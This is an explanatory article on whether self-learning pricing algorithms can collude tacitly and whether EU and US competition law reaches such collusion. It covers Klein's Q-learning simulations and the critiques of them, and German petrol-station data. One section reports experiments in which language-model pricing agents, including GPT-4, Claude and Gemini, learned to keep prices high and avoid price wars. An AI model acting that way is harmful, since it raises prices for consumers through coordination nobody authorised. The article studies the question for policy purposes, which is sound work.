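# Timo Klein on competition policy for autonomous pricing algorithms

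## What competition law prohibits, and the debate on pricing algorithms from 2015 to 2019

Timo Klein is a Dutch competition economist who works on pricing algorithms, the computer programs firms use to set their prices. He received his doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in 2020, after a traineeship with the chief economist's team in the European Commission's competition department in 2018 and 2019. In April 2020 he joined Oxera, a consultancy that advises companies, regulators and lawyers on the economics of competition. That August he also began teaching competition economics at Utrecht University.

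In Klein's best-known experiment, simple learning programs competed on price in a simulated market and ended up keeping prices high, although nobody had programmed them to and they could not communicate. In 2020 and 2021 he argued from such results that competition law focuses on communication between people, so it may not reach firms whose software has learned to keep prices high without it. Whether he is right depends largely on the line courts drew, decades before anyone priced by algorithm, between what the law forbids and what it allows.

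### High prices without a word

In an invented example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each earn €10,000 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it draws away customers and earns €18,000 in the week before the other responds. A price war follows, in which each earns €4,000 a week. Undercutting therefore brings in an extra €8,000 once and costs €6,000 for every week of the war. If the war lasts two weeks or more, undercutting is a bad idea for an owner who cares about next month's earnings.

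Economists write the condition more generally. Let π_C be a firm's profit per period while the high price holds, π_D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and π_N its profit per period in a price war. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one euro of profit in the next period. If the threatened war would last for good, the high price holds as long as

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

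For the petrol stations, the right-hand side is 8/14, or about 0.57, so an owner who values a euro received next week at 57 cents or more today keeps the price unchanged. The owners don't need to talk, since each can see the other's price on the sign across the road.

The faster a rival responds, the less a station gains by undercutting. If the rival responds after one day instead of seven, the station that undercuts keeps only about a seventh of the gain. *Pricing algorithms* (2018), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes the limiting case, in which rivals respond without delay. Firms then have nothing to gain from undercutting, and the high price can hold however little they care about the future. This explains the interest in software that can check and change prices thousands of times a day.

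The arithmetic explains why a high price can last once it is set, but not how two firms settle on one without discussing it. Most markets are also more complicated than a road with two petrol stations, since costs and products differ and high profits attract new competitors. The usual view was long that the problem arose only in a few markets with very few sellers, visible prices and high barriers to entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, described that view in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) and warned that algorithms might make it out of date.

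Economists call it explicit collusion when competitors keep prices high through communication or agreement, and tacit collusion when each does so only by anticipating how the others will react. Either way, customers pay a supra-competitive price, one above the level that competition would produce. Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar whom the OECD quotes, wrote that coordination which raises prices has "essentially the same economic consequences" however the firms bring it about. Lawyers, by contrast, ask how the firms raised prices.

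Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, quotes a practical reason for the difference from Stephen Breyer's 1988 appeals court judgment in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute*. Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for tacit collusion, though he did not consider such collusion desirable. A court can order two firms to stop meeting, but it cannot sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the station across the road when setting its price.

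### What an authority or claimant has to prove

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. An agreement requires what EU courts call a concurrence of wills, meaning that the firms share an intention to act in a certain way on the market and express it somehow. In *Suiker Unie v Commission* (1975), the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

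The test is whether there has been direct or indirect contact between competitors that has the object or effect of influencing a competitor's conduct or revealing to it what a firm intends to do. In the same judgment, the Court held that firms remain free to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors are doing or seem likely to do. A petrol station may therefore watch a rival's prices and match them, but its owner may not ring the rival's owner to say what the station will charge on Monday.

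American law reaches much the same result under different rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all of these as requiring an agreement. In *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the agreement need not be formal and that "a common design and understanding, or a meeting of minds" is enough. Taken literally, those words might cover the petrol stations, but courts have not read them that broadly, because a seller with few rivals often has good reasons of its own to follow a price rise. Parallel prices are therefore as consistent with independent decisions as with an agreement. Claimants must also present "plus factors", which are evidence that points to coordination rather than mere interdependence, such as messages in which the firms tell each other their intentions.

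There is a grey area between rivals communicating directly and merely watching each other's prices, and computers were used in it well before anyone worried about machine learning. In the early 1990s, American airlines sent their fares every day to a clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and the other airlines. According to the US Department of Justice, airlines used the "first ticket date" field to announce increases many weeks ahead. If rivals matched the announcement, all the fares went up on that date. According to the OECD, the department would have had great difficulty proving explicit coordination. It settled the case, and the airlines promised to stop announcing most increases in advance.

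### The poster cartel

The first well-known case about pricing algorithms was legally much simpler. In 2015 the Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, with conspiring with other sellers to fix prices between September 2013 and January 2014. The sellers had agreed on their prices, then shared pricing algorithms and programmed them to carry out the agreement. The case was the department's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at online commerce.

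In the related British case, the CMA found in 2016 that two sellers of posters and frames on Amazon's UK site, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The software monitored both firms' prices and adjusted them. The firms stayed in touch by ordinary means to check that the arrangement was working and to fix problems with the software. The Department of Justice brought its own case against Trod.

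Existing law covered this case easily because people had made an agreement, which Klein notes the authorities proved with old-fashioned e-mails. The software made the cartel easier to run. It spotted price cuts quickly, was less prone to mistakes, and took pricing away from the sales staff, who in an ordinary cartel may be tempted to undercut for a bonus. But the sellers had agreed to collude before they switched it on, so the case is not evidence that software can start a cartel by itself.

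### Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios

Two competition lawyers, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, introduced the debate's main terms in a 2015 article and a 2016 book, *Virtual Competition*. They described four scenarios, each with less human involvement in the collusion than the last. In the messenger scenario, people agree to fix prices and use computers to carry out the agreement, as the poster cartel did.

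In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors coordinate through a common third party, for instance by buying their pricing from the same software supplier. The CMA thought the risk was greatest where the supplier serves a large part of the market, uses several clients' private data in its calculations, or has reason to maximise the clients' joint profit. In Europe, the central legal question is then what the clients knew. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of an online booking system had capped travel agencies' discounts at 3% and posted a message telling them so. The Court of Justice held that an agency took part in a concerted practice only if it was aware of the message. An agency that knew could still clear itself, for example by publicly distancing itself from the cap or reporting it to the authorities.

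In the predictable agent scenario, firms do not need a common supplier. Each designs its own software to react to the market in a foreseeable way, such as by matching every price cut at once. Rivals notice and stop cutting prices because cuts no longer win customers. The firms chose these designs without contacting each other, so Ezrachi and Stucke saw a possible opening in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and reaches further than the Sherman Act. They suggested that the US Federal Trade Commission might use it against firms that developed their algorithms to obtain an anticompetitive result, or that knew such a result was probable.

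In the digital eye scenario, which the 2015 article called the autonomous machine, not even the algorithm's design is aimed at collusion. The firm gives the algorithm a goal such as maximum profit, and the algorithm learns by experiment how to reach it. If several algorithms in a market arrive at high prices, their developers may have neither intended nor been able to predict the outcome. This is autonomous algorithmic collusion, the subject of Klein's work. It fits the existing rules worst of all the scenarios, since it involves neither contact between the firms nor a human plan. The CMA, in a paper that otherwise avoided legal analysis, remarked that both the predictable agent and the autonomous machine would be hard to bring within Article 101.

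### Officials on self-learning algorithms, 2017 to 2019

Three members of the OECD's competition staff wrote its 2017 report as a background note for a discussion that June. They thought that algorithms that learn faster than people would probably reach a cooperative outcome by rapid trial and error in markets already prone to collusion, but they conceded that nobody knew how this would happen. Their evidence came from simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and betraying each other. Fast-learning programs had scored well in these simulations. This is weak evidence because a player in the game has only two options, while a shop has hundreds of possible prices, and because scoring well against slower opponents is different from two sellers raising prices together.

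The OECD called the feared result "virtual collusion", meaning collusion in effect but not in form. It knew of no case or investigation that had found any, and concluded that regulating conduct nobody had yet observed would be hard to justify. But it also expected such collusion to be very hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence against its existence than it might seem. The OECD thought it was too early to answer the main legal question, whether a "meeting of algorithms" might count as a meeting of minds. It advised studying markets first and reconsidering the concept of agreement only if research showed that algorithms were raising prices. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017), two of the three OECD authors, wrote that August that "the jury is still out" and reported that some commentators took the subject no more seriously than stories about machines seizing control.

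A year later, the CMA was more sceptical. It found that pricing algorithms were widely used on online platforms, but it regarded hub-and-spoke collusion as the most immediate risk, because that only requires firms to adopt the same pricing model. It considered self-learning collusion possible in principle, but its likelihood unknown. Its main objection was that simulations usually fix the algorithm each firm uses, whereas a real firm can replace its algorithm with one that undercuts its rival. On this view, firms that delegate pricing to software still have an incentive to cheat when they choose the software.

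In a 2016 theoretical model, however, the economist Bruno Salcedo had shown that if firms can revise their algorithms only rarely, and can read one another's between revisions, profits end up close to those of a monopolist. The CMA doubted that firms could read a rival's algorithm completely enough to know how it would respond in situations that had never arisen. If they could, it added, reading the algorithm might itself be a form of communication.

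The experiments available in 2018 did not settle the matter either. Some simple programs cooperated under perfect information, but a little noise in the observed prices often disrupted their cooperation, and many learning algorithms ended at the competitive price. The CMA mentioned Q-learning, a basic method that estimates by trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. It assumes a stable environment, but a rival that is also learning makes the environment unstable. In one simulation by David Foster, several firms using the same trial-and-error algorithm reached a collusive outcome, but coordination failed when only one large firm used it. The CMA's tentative view was that algorithms might tip already susceptible markets into collusion but would probably not bring lasting collusion to highly competitive ones. It sounded more worried in its 2021 review, *Algorithms*,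 which called collusion "an increasingly significant risk" if more complex pricing algorithms were to spread.

By November 2019 the French and German competition authorities, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt, had better experiments to draw on, including an early version of Klein's. In *Algorithms and Competition* (2019) they accepted that learning algorithms had achieved some degree of collusion in many of these experiments, but doubted that the results would carry over to real markets. The simulated markets typically had two firms, steady demand, no new entrants and few permitted prices. Learning was also slow. In one experiment the algorithms needed 70,000 rounds on average, which is about 190 years at one price change a day or seven weeks at one a minute. A firm whose software learned while setting real prices might lose money throughout that period. Relaxing one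 assumption at a time had often weakened the collusion only a little, but nobody had tested relaxing several at once, and the authorities called the question open.

The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt considered that an algorithm that merely observes, analyses and reacts to its rivals' public prices is usually adapting intelligently in the sense of *Suiker Unie*, which is lawful. Article 101 would apply only if the algorithms somehow communicated, for example by opening a private channel to exchange sensitive information. The authorities admitted that lawful adaptation and communication could be hard to tell apart. An algorithm that raises a price for a few minutes in the middle of the night, when hardly anyone is buying, may be signalling to competitors' software or experimenting in order to learn, and an authority would have to decide which from the facts of the case. They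 wrote that existing law had been sufficient for every situation they had considered so far, and that it was too early to think about widening Article 101 while nobody could tell what kinds of cases would come.

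## Klein's simulation and the evidence on whether algorithms collude, from 2018 to 2026

Firms that want to collude tacitly have to settle on the same high price, usually from among many that would work. In 2017 the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis argued that software does not solve this problem. An algorithm may notice and respond to a rival's price cut immediately, but the competitors still have to settle on one collusive outcome and a way of deterring anyone from deviating from it. Based largely on laboratory experiments, Kühn and Tadelis thought that firms could realistically do this only by communicating illegally.

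In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018), Klein let two learning algorithms compete in a simulated market to see whether they could collude without communicating. He revised the paper in November 2020, and the RAND Journal of Economics published it in 2021.

### Two sellers taking turns

Klein took his market from a 1988 model by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Two firms sell identical products and have no costs. They take turns setting a price, so each price stands for two periods and the rival can respond halfway through. Prices run from 0 to 1, in six equal steps in the baseline, which gives seven possible prices. Demand is 1 minus the price. The cheaper firm serves all of it, and firms with equal prices split it equally. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1/2, which earns each firm 0.125 per period.

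The algorithms start with no information about demand. Each is programmed only to maximise its own long-run profit. It takes its rival's current price as input, sets its own price and receives the resulting profit as feedback. It has no memory of earlier prices, so it can punish a rival only by responding to the rival's current price.

Both firms use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the CMA had discussed in 2018. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a rival's price and a price of its own, 49 entries in the baseline. The entry Q(p, s) is its estimate of the long-run profit from charging p when the rival charges s. After trying p, the algorithm waits for the rival's new price, s′, and then corrects that entry:

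Q(p, s) ← (1 − α) Q(p, s) + α [π(p, s) + δ π(p, s′) + δ² max Q(p′, s′)]

The square brackets contain the new estimate, which has three parts. The first is the profit π in the period when the firm sets its price, and the second is the profit in the next period, after the rival has responded. The third is the highest long-run value the table gives for any price p′ the firm could choose next. The discount factor δ, from the petrol station example, is 0.95 here, so profit loses 5% of its value with each period of delay. The weight α, here 0.3, determines how quickly new experience replaces old. Since two of the three parts depend on the rival's response, the algorithm can learn that a price cut that raises profit now will reduce it later.

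An algorithm that always chose the price it currently rated best would learn little about other prices. Klein's algorithms therefore chose every price at random at first, then did so gradually less often. Halfway through a run they picked a random price once in a thousand turns, and by the end once in a million.

### Where prices settled

Klein ran the baseline simulation 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each. He counted a run as a collusive equilibrium if profits exceeded a competitive benchmark of about 0.061 per firm per period and the two strategies formed a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy alone. To check for a Nash equilibrium, he held one algorithm's strategy fixed, calculated the best response to it, and compared this with what the other algorithm had learned.

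Of the 1,000 runs, 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, including 241 in which the firms reached the joint-profit maximum. This partly answers Kühn and Tadelis, since most pairs settled on a stable high price without communicating, but most did not find the most profitable one. Coordination was easier because both firms used the same kind of algorithm and had only seven prices to choose from. Klein reports similar results when the two algorithms learn at different speeds.

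The small number of available prices mattered more. With 24 steps between the lowest and highest price instead of six, almost no run ended in a Nash equilibrium. The firms gradually undercut each other until one jumped back to a high price, and then the undercutting resumed. This pattern, called an Edgeworth price cycle, is common in petrol markets. In the simulation, the same firm always made the costly jump, while its rival waited and earned more. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, so customers would still overpay. But the firm that kept jumping could have earned more with another strategy, so these cycles are not collusive equilibria by Klein's own definition. His clearest result came from the version with seven prices, which is also the furthest from practice because real shops have far more prices to choose from.

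### The forced-deviation test

A high price alone does not prove collusion, because the algorithms may simply have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Economists look for a reward-punishment strategy, which keeps prices high as long as the rival does the same and responds to a price cut with temporarily low prices. In the forced-deviation test, the experimenter waits until the algorithms have finished learning, makes one of them cut its price, then lets both follow their learned strategies and observes whether the other punishes the cut.

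In a hypothetical example, not taken from Klein's runs, firms A and B both charge 1/2 until the experimenter makes A cut its price to 1/3. B responds with 1/6, A matches that, and B then returns to 1/2. A does the same one period later, and from then on each firm earns 0.125 again.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | Discounted at 0.95 | Discounted profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
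| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| Total | | | | 0.404 | 0.464 |

Firm A nearly doubles its profit in the first period but is worse off over all four periods. Klein found the same on average when he applied the test to the 241 runs at the joint-profit maximum. The forced price cut set off a downward spiral that cost the deviating firm more than it had gained, and prices returned to 1/2 within a few periods.

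The example also shows why the test is not enough by itself. B punishes a small price cut but responds to a price of 1/6 by returning to 1/2, so A could cut to 1/6 and stay there, earning 0.139 in every period instead of 0.125. The two strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though the test produced what looks like a textbook punishment. Klein's comparison with the best possible response would have revealed this.

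*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used the same test in a market where Q-learning algorithms set prices simultaneously. It also found high prices, and a limited period of punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. These algorithms had to store both firms' previous prices, which Klein's did not need to do because they took turns setting prices.

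### Half a million periods

Klein called his simulation a proof of concept and thought it unlikely that any firm would set prices by Q-learning alone. The method needs long and costly experimentation. At one period a minute, 500,000 periods take almost a year, and the firm would charge mostly random prices early on. The algorithm may also have to learn again whenever a competitor enters or costs change, and it is not guaranteed to settle on a particular outcome. Klein suggested that firms might train the algorithm in a simulation first, or build in a model of demand so that it has less to learn, but he tried neither.

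Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that such slow learning makes collusion practically worthless to the firm, given the objective the firm has set. They examined the algorithm of Calvano and colleagues, which earned 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit but took at least 400,000 periods to settle. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the present value of its profits, and during those 165 periods the algorithm chooses prices almost entirely at random. The same calculation applies to Klein's simulation, which has the same discount factor and runs for 500,000 periods.

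Klein found that learning broke down when he set the discount factor too close to 1, and den Boer and colleagues found that collusive equilibria disappeared. The result therefore can't be defended by arguing that the factor should be much closer to 1 because a real firm barely discounts from one minute to the next.

They also criticised the forced-deviation test. In a simplified model with only two prices, where they could work out every equilibrium, they constructed a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium, even though it answers a price cut with a matching cut, then returns to the high price, and leaves the deviating firm worse off. When they simulated this model, about 43% of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, but both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. Much of the high pricing therefore had some other cause, such as incomplete learning.

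The journal Management Science later published a revised version of *Artificial Collusion*. The revision adds that, to collude, competitors must all start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule the authors tried outperforms that algorithm. It suggests that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software so closely.

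The critique makes it hard to regard plain Q-learning as a practical threat, but it does not refute Klein's narrower claim that autonomous algorithmic collusion is possible in principle. He reached his count of 667 runs by calculating best responses, not by inspecting price charts. In his market, a firm that undercuts takes every customer, so a steady high price can be an equilibrium only if the rival's response would make the undercutter lose more than it gains. Communication is therefore not strictly necessary for collusion. However, Kühn and Tadelis had made a claim about realistic conditions, and assessing that claim requires evidence on software that firms would actually use.

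### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to disclose their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how margins changed when stations adopted it. According to Klein's summary of their working paper, margins rose by 28% on average where two competing stations had both adopted algorithms. They rose gradually, as one would expect if the software was learning to coordinate.

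No public record shows which stations adopted the software or when. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) infer adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that the team looked at four measures, including the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

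Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their margins. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, on the reasoning that head offices often help their stations pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, and by much more at stations with local competitors than at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. Stations in markets where all had adopted also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

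The larger gains in competitive markets suggest that competition weakened, since software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors just as much. The quick response to price cuts also looks like punishment. But the researchers never saw the software. They could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, in which case this might be hub-and-spoke collusion. Nor could they tell whether the algorithms had learned their responses or followed a programmed rule. Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any station or software firm. The study is good evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in a real market, but much weaker evidence that they do so in the way Klein simulated.

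### Language models as price setters

In a 2020 article for Oxera, Klein wrote that advances in artificial intelligence might overcome the practical limits of autonomous collusion "sooner than we might expect". Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) quote this prediction in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* and say that their experiments confirm it. Large language models have been trained on large amounts of text, so they can start setting sensible prices without long trial and error.

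Fish and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in much the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy received up to 100 past periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose well above the competitive level in runs of only 300 periods.

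Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions repeated that long-run profit was the goal, the firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. When they instead mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, but most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in their runs and inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set higher prices. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting, it set lower prices.

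They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, and prices still settled above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The language models learn faster, which addresses the main complaint about Q-learning, but the simulated market was still simple and stable. The evidence of punishment is weaker than Klein's because it consists of the models' notes and a statistical tendency to follow the rival's last price, with no calculation of best responses.

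Two identical models are also an easy case for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the competitors in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning algorithm that kept learning, it was 8%. The gap rose to 36% with three agents, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

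Later results make it less certain that using a variety of models protects customers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with its reasoning turned down as far as possible. When every seller used Anthropic's Claude, they earned 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Sellers earned 72% when they all used Google's Gemini and 24% when they all used DeepSeek. Those using only GPT earned none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, although markets with one seller using each provider's model were. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, having four sellers weakened collusion considerably, so how far a larger number of sellers protects customers seems to depend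 on the model. Lee's ranking may not hold for stronger models.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects the language model to its business. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested markets in which, as in Klein's, the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price, including PPO, a newer reinforcement learning method than Q-learning. Language models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that received only a summary and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. The second setup is also much cheaper to run, so sellers of low-value goods have a reason to choose it.

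These experiments also bear on the CMA's 2018 objection that a firm can always replace its algorithm with one that undercuts its rivals. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different instructions, the firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more, although both still charged supra-competitive prices. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, while Gemini, which did most to raise the price, earned less than Claude. A firm choosing between these models on profit would pick DeepSeek. If all four sellers did so, they would be in the all-DeepSeek market, which captured only 24% of the collusive gain, well below the Claude and Gemini markets but still above the competitive level.

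## Klein's argument of 2020 that the law leaves a gap, and the question of liability

In July 2020 Klein published the essay *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, writing in a personal capacity and not for Oxera. In it he challenged three claims common among sceptics: that there were almost no cases of algorithmic collusion and so no reason to worry, that existing competition law could handle more cases if any turned up, and that any kind of collusion the law could not handle was still science fiction.

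Klein used his simulation to answer the claim that autonomous collusion is science fiction, though he conceded that immediate concern about it would be "overblown". The other two claims are about court records and what the law covers, so he could not answer them with a simulation.

### What a lack of cases proves

Schrepel, a lawyer at Utrecht University, gave the bluntest statement of both in February 2020. In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, he complained that no authority had measured how often algorithms collude. He had searched a legal database for American cases that mentioned both algorithms and Section 1 of the Sherman Act and found 13, hardly any of which concerned algorithmic collusion. A search for the phrase "algorithmic collusion" found none. He attributed the subject's popularity to publication bias and wanted authorities to spend their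 time where they could already measure harm to consumers.

Klein replied that a lack of proof does not mean there is no collusion, and gave two reasons. The first was that the shortage of cases is suspicious. Collusion is very profitable and software seems to make it easy, so the poster sellers can hardly have been the only ones, and others may have escaped detection. This argument is weak because if a shortage of cases suggests hidden collusion, no court record could count against the worry, since many cases would also suggest collusion. It also fits poorly with Klein's own results, which show that learning to collude is difficult.

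His other, much better reason is that firms may use software to sustain a tacit understanding, which is generally lawful and so produces no convictions. Schrepel's search therefore could not have found the conduct that worries Klein, however common it was. Klein pointed to RepricerExpress, a supplier of pricing software for Amazon sellers, which advertised features to help its customers "detect and avoid a price war". A seller who pursues that aim alone breaks no law, though a competition authority may dislike it.

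So the lack of cases is weak evidence either way. Klein drew much the same practical conclusion as Schrepel, that authorities and academics should collect evidence. The German petrol study appeared a month later. Schrepel did not apply his own standard consistently. He considered collusion through blockchains urgent, while admitting that nobody had measured it. He distinguished the two because he thought the law could cope with algorithms but not with blockchains.

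### "A guy named Bob"

Schrepel called algorithmic collusion "old wine in new bottles". He accepted that an algorithm might decide by itself to break the law, but he had no doubt that lawyers could assign liability to the firm using it, the firm that made it, an individual or even the algorithm. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had proposed a test that replaces the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Under her test, if Bob may not do something, the algorithm may not do it either. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the same year that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program".

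Klein thought both might be missing the point. Even where Bob's conduct would plainly be illegal, software makes it easier to carry out. It also reduces the need for managers to write to each other, and the poster sellers were convicted because of their e-mails. These are good reasons to worry about enforcement, but they do not show a gap in the law, because a cartel is illegal even if nobody detects it.

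His remaining objection is that competition law was made for human suspects and relies on finding communication between them. Suppose that Bob runs one of the two petrol stations. Every morning he matches the price he sees across the road, and he never speaks to the other station's owner. His employer is responsible for what he does, but he has done nothing illegal. The same would be true if a learning program replaced him. Under Ohlhausen's test, applied consistently, the conduct that Klein describes is therefore legal. Vestager's principle and Schrepel's confidence in lawyers face the same difficulty, because no one can be held responsible for an infringement that hasn't occurred.

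### Communication, conduct and prices

At the end of the November 2020 version of his simulation paper, Klein explained why the law focuses on communication. He divided collusion between people into three stages: competitors communicate their intentions, they adopt the collusive conduct, and prices rise as a result. He took this account from Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, and from an article in Science that Harrington wrote with Calvano and three colleagues.

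The collusive conduct is the reward-punishment strategy. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that American law prohibits certain ways of arriving at this strategy and the high prices it produces, but not the strategy or the prices themselves. In practice, courts want evidence that the firms communicated.

This is because the other two stages are so hard to prove. If one firm regularly follows another's price rises, both may face the same rising costs, or one may be inviting the other to collude and the other accepting. Which explanation is right depends on what the managers were thinking. EU law has the same problem. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Messages between competitors are much better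 evidence, and investigators can find them in a raid.

When algorithms learn to collude by themselves, there are no messages to find, but their strategies, unlike a manager's, are on record. In Klein's baseline simulation, an algorithm's table showed how it would respond to each of its rival's prices. Klein concluded that authorities could audit and test algorithms for collusive strategies, and gave his forced-deviation test as an example.

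### Does inspection answer Breyer?

Klein used the same point to answer Breyer's question in *Clamp-All* of how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. He thought a court might be able to devise a remedy when algorithms set the prices, because one can in principle inspect an algorithm and see how its price depends on the rival's.

This helps more with the problem of proof than with Breyer's question of what the court should order. In the invented example of the forced-deviation test, firm B responded to a price of 1/3 by charging 1/6. An inspector could see that response in B's table but could not tell from it whether B was colluding. A firm that cared only about the current period would also charge 1/6, because it would earn 0.139 instead of the 0.111 it would earn by matching the price. The suspicious entry is B's response to a price of 1/2. B also charges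 1/2 and earns 0.125, although it could earn 0.222 by undercutting. It does not undercut because it has learned how A would react. To prohibit that, a court would have to tell B to ignore A's likely reaction, which is the order Breyer thought impossible.

Klein did not propose such an order, but with software it is at least technically possible. A programmer can make an algorithm maximise only immediate profit, whereas nobody can make the owner of a petrol station stop thinking about next week. When Klein set the discount factor low, his algorithms consistently learned to compete. The order would have a serious drawback, since a firm also has innocent reasons to think ahead, such as managing its stock or keeping its regular customers.

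An inspector looking for collusive strategies would also miss some high prices. Many pricing programs estimate only how to maximise profit in the current period, so they cannot learn to threaten retaliation. Klein noted that they may still overcharge if they ignore competitors, because they then underestimate how many customers a higher price drives away. Commercial software often considers only identical products and overlooks close substitutes.

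### Proposals for liability

Klein proposed no liability rule, but he wrote that it would be problematic to treat algorithmic pricing as a restriction "by object", the category of agreements that EU law prohibits without proof of their effects. Otherwise, he wrote that the basis of competition law might need rethinking and referred readers to Harrington and the legal scholar Michal Gal.

Harrington first explains why firms would escape liability under the Sherman Act as it stands. He imagines two managers who each adopt a learning program without knowing of the other's choice or being able to predict what the program will do. When prices rise, the managers have neither communicated nor reached an understanding. Companies are liable even for employees who disobey instructions, so they might also be liable for an understanding between their programs. Harrington doubts that a program understands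 anything, and doubts even more that a court would say it did. In 2017 the US Department of Justice likewise considered liability unlikely where firms independently adopt the same or similar pricing algorithms.

Other lawyers had argued that a firm has no excuse, because its programmers could have made the software comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington asked what compliance would mean. The software would have to avoid sending messages to competitors, but it could still coordinate through its prices, which is lawful when people do it. After years of published experiments, managers can less easily claim not to know what their software might do. But knowledge alone doesn't make coordination illegal, since the two petrol station owners know exactly why their prices stay high and are breaking no law.

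Harrington's solution is to prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, whatever the firm knew or intended. An authority would read the code or, where a neural network makes the code uninformative, feed the program different market conditions and record its prices. He judges any definition of the prohibited algorithms by a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(prohibited | collusive) / P(prohibited | competitive)

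The numerator is the probability that the authority finds a collusive algorithm to be prohibited, and the denominator is the probability that it wrongly finds a competitive one to be prohibited. Suppose these are 90% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 18. Even then, if only one algorithm in a hundred is collusive, about 85% of the algorithms the authority finds to be prohibited will be competitive. An authority would therefore need other grounds for suspicion before it tested a firm's algorithm.

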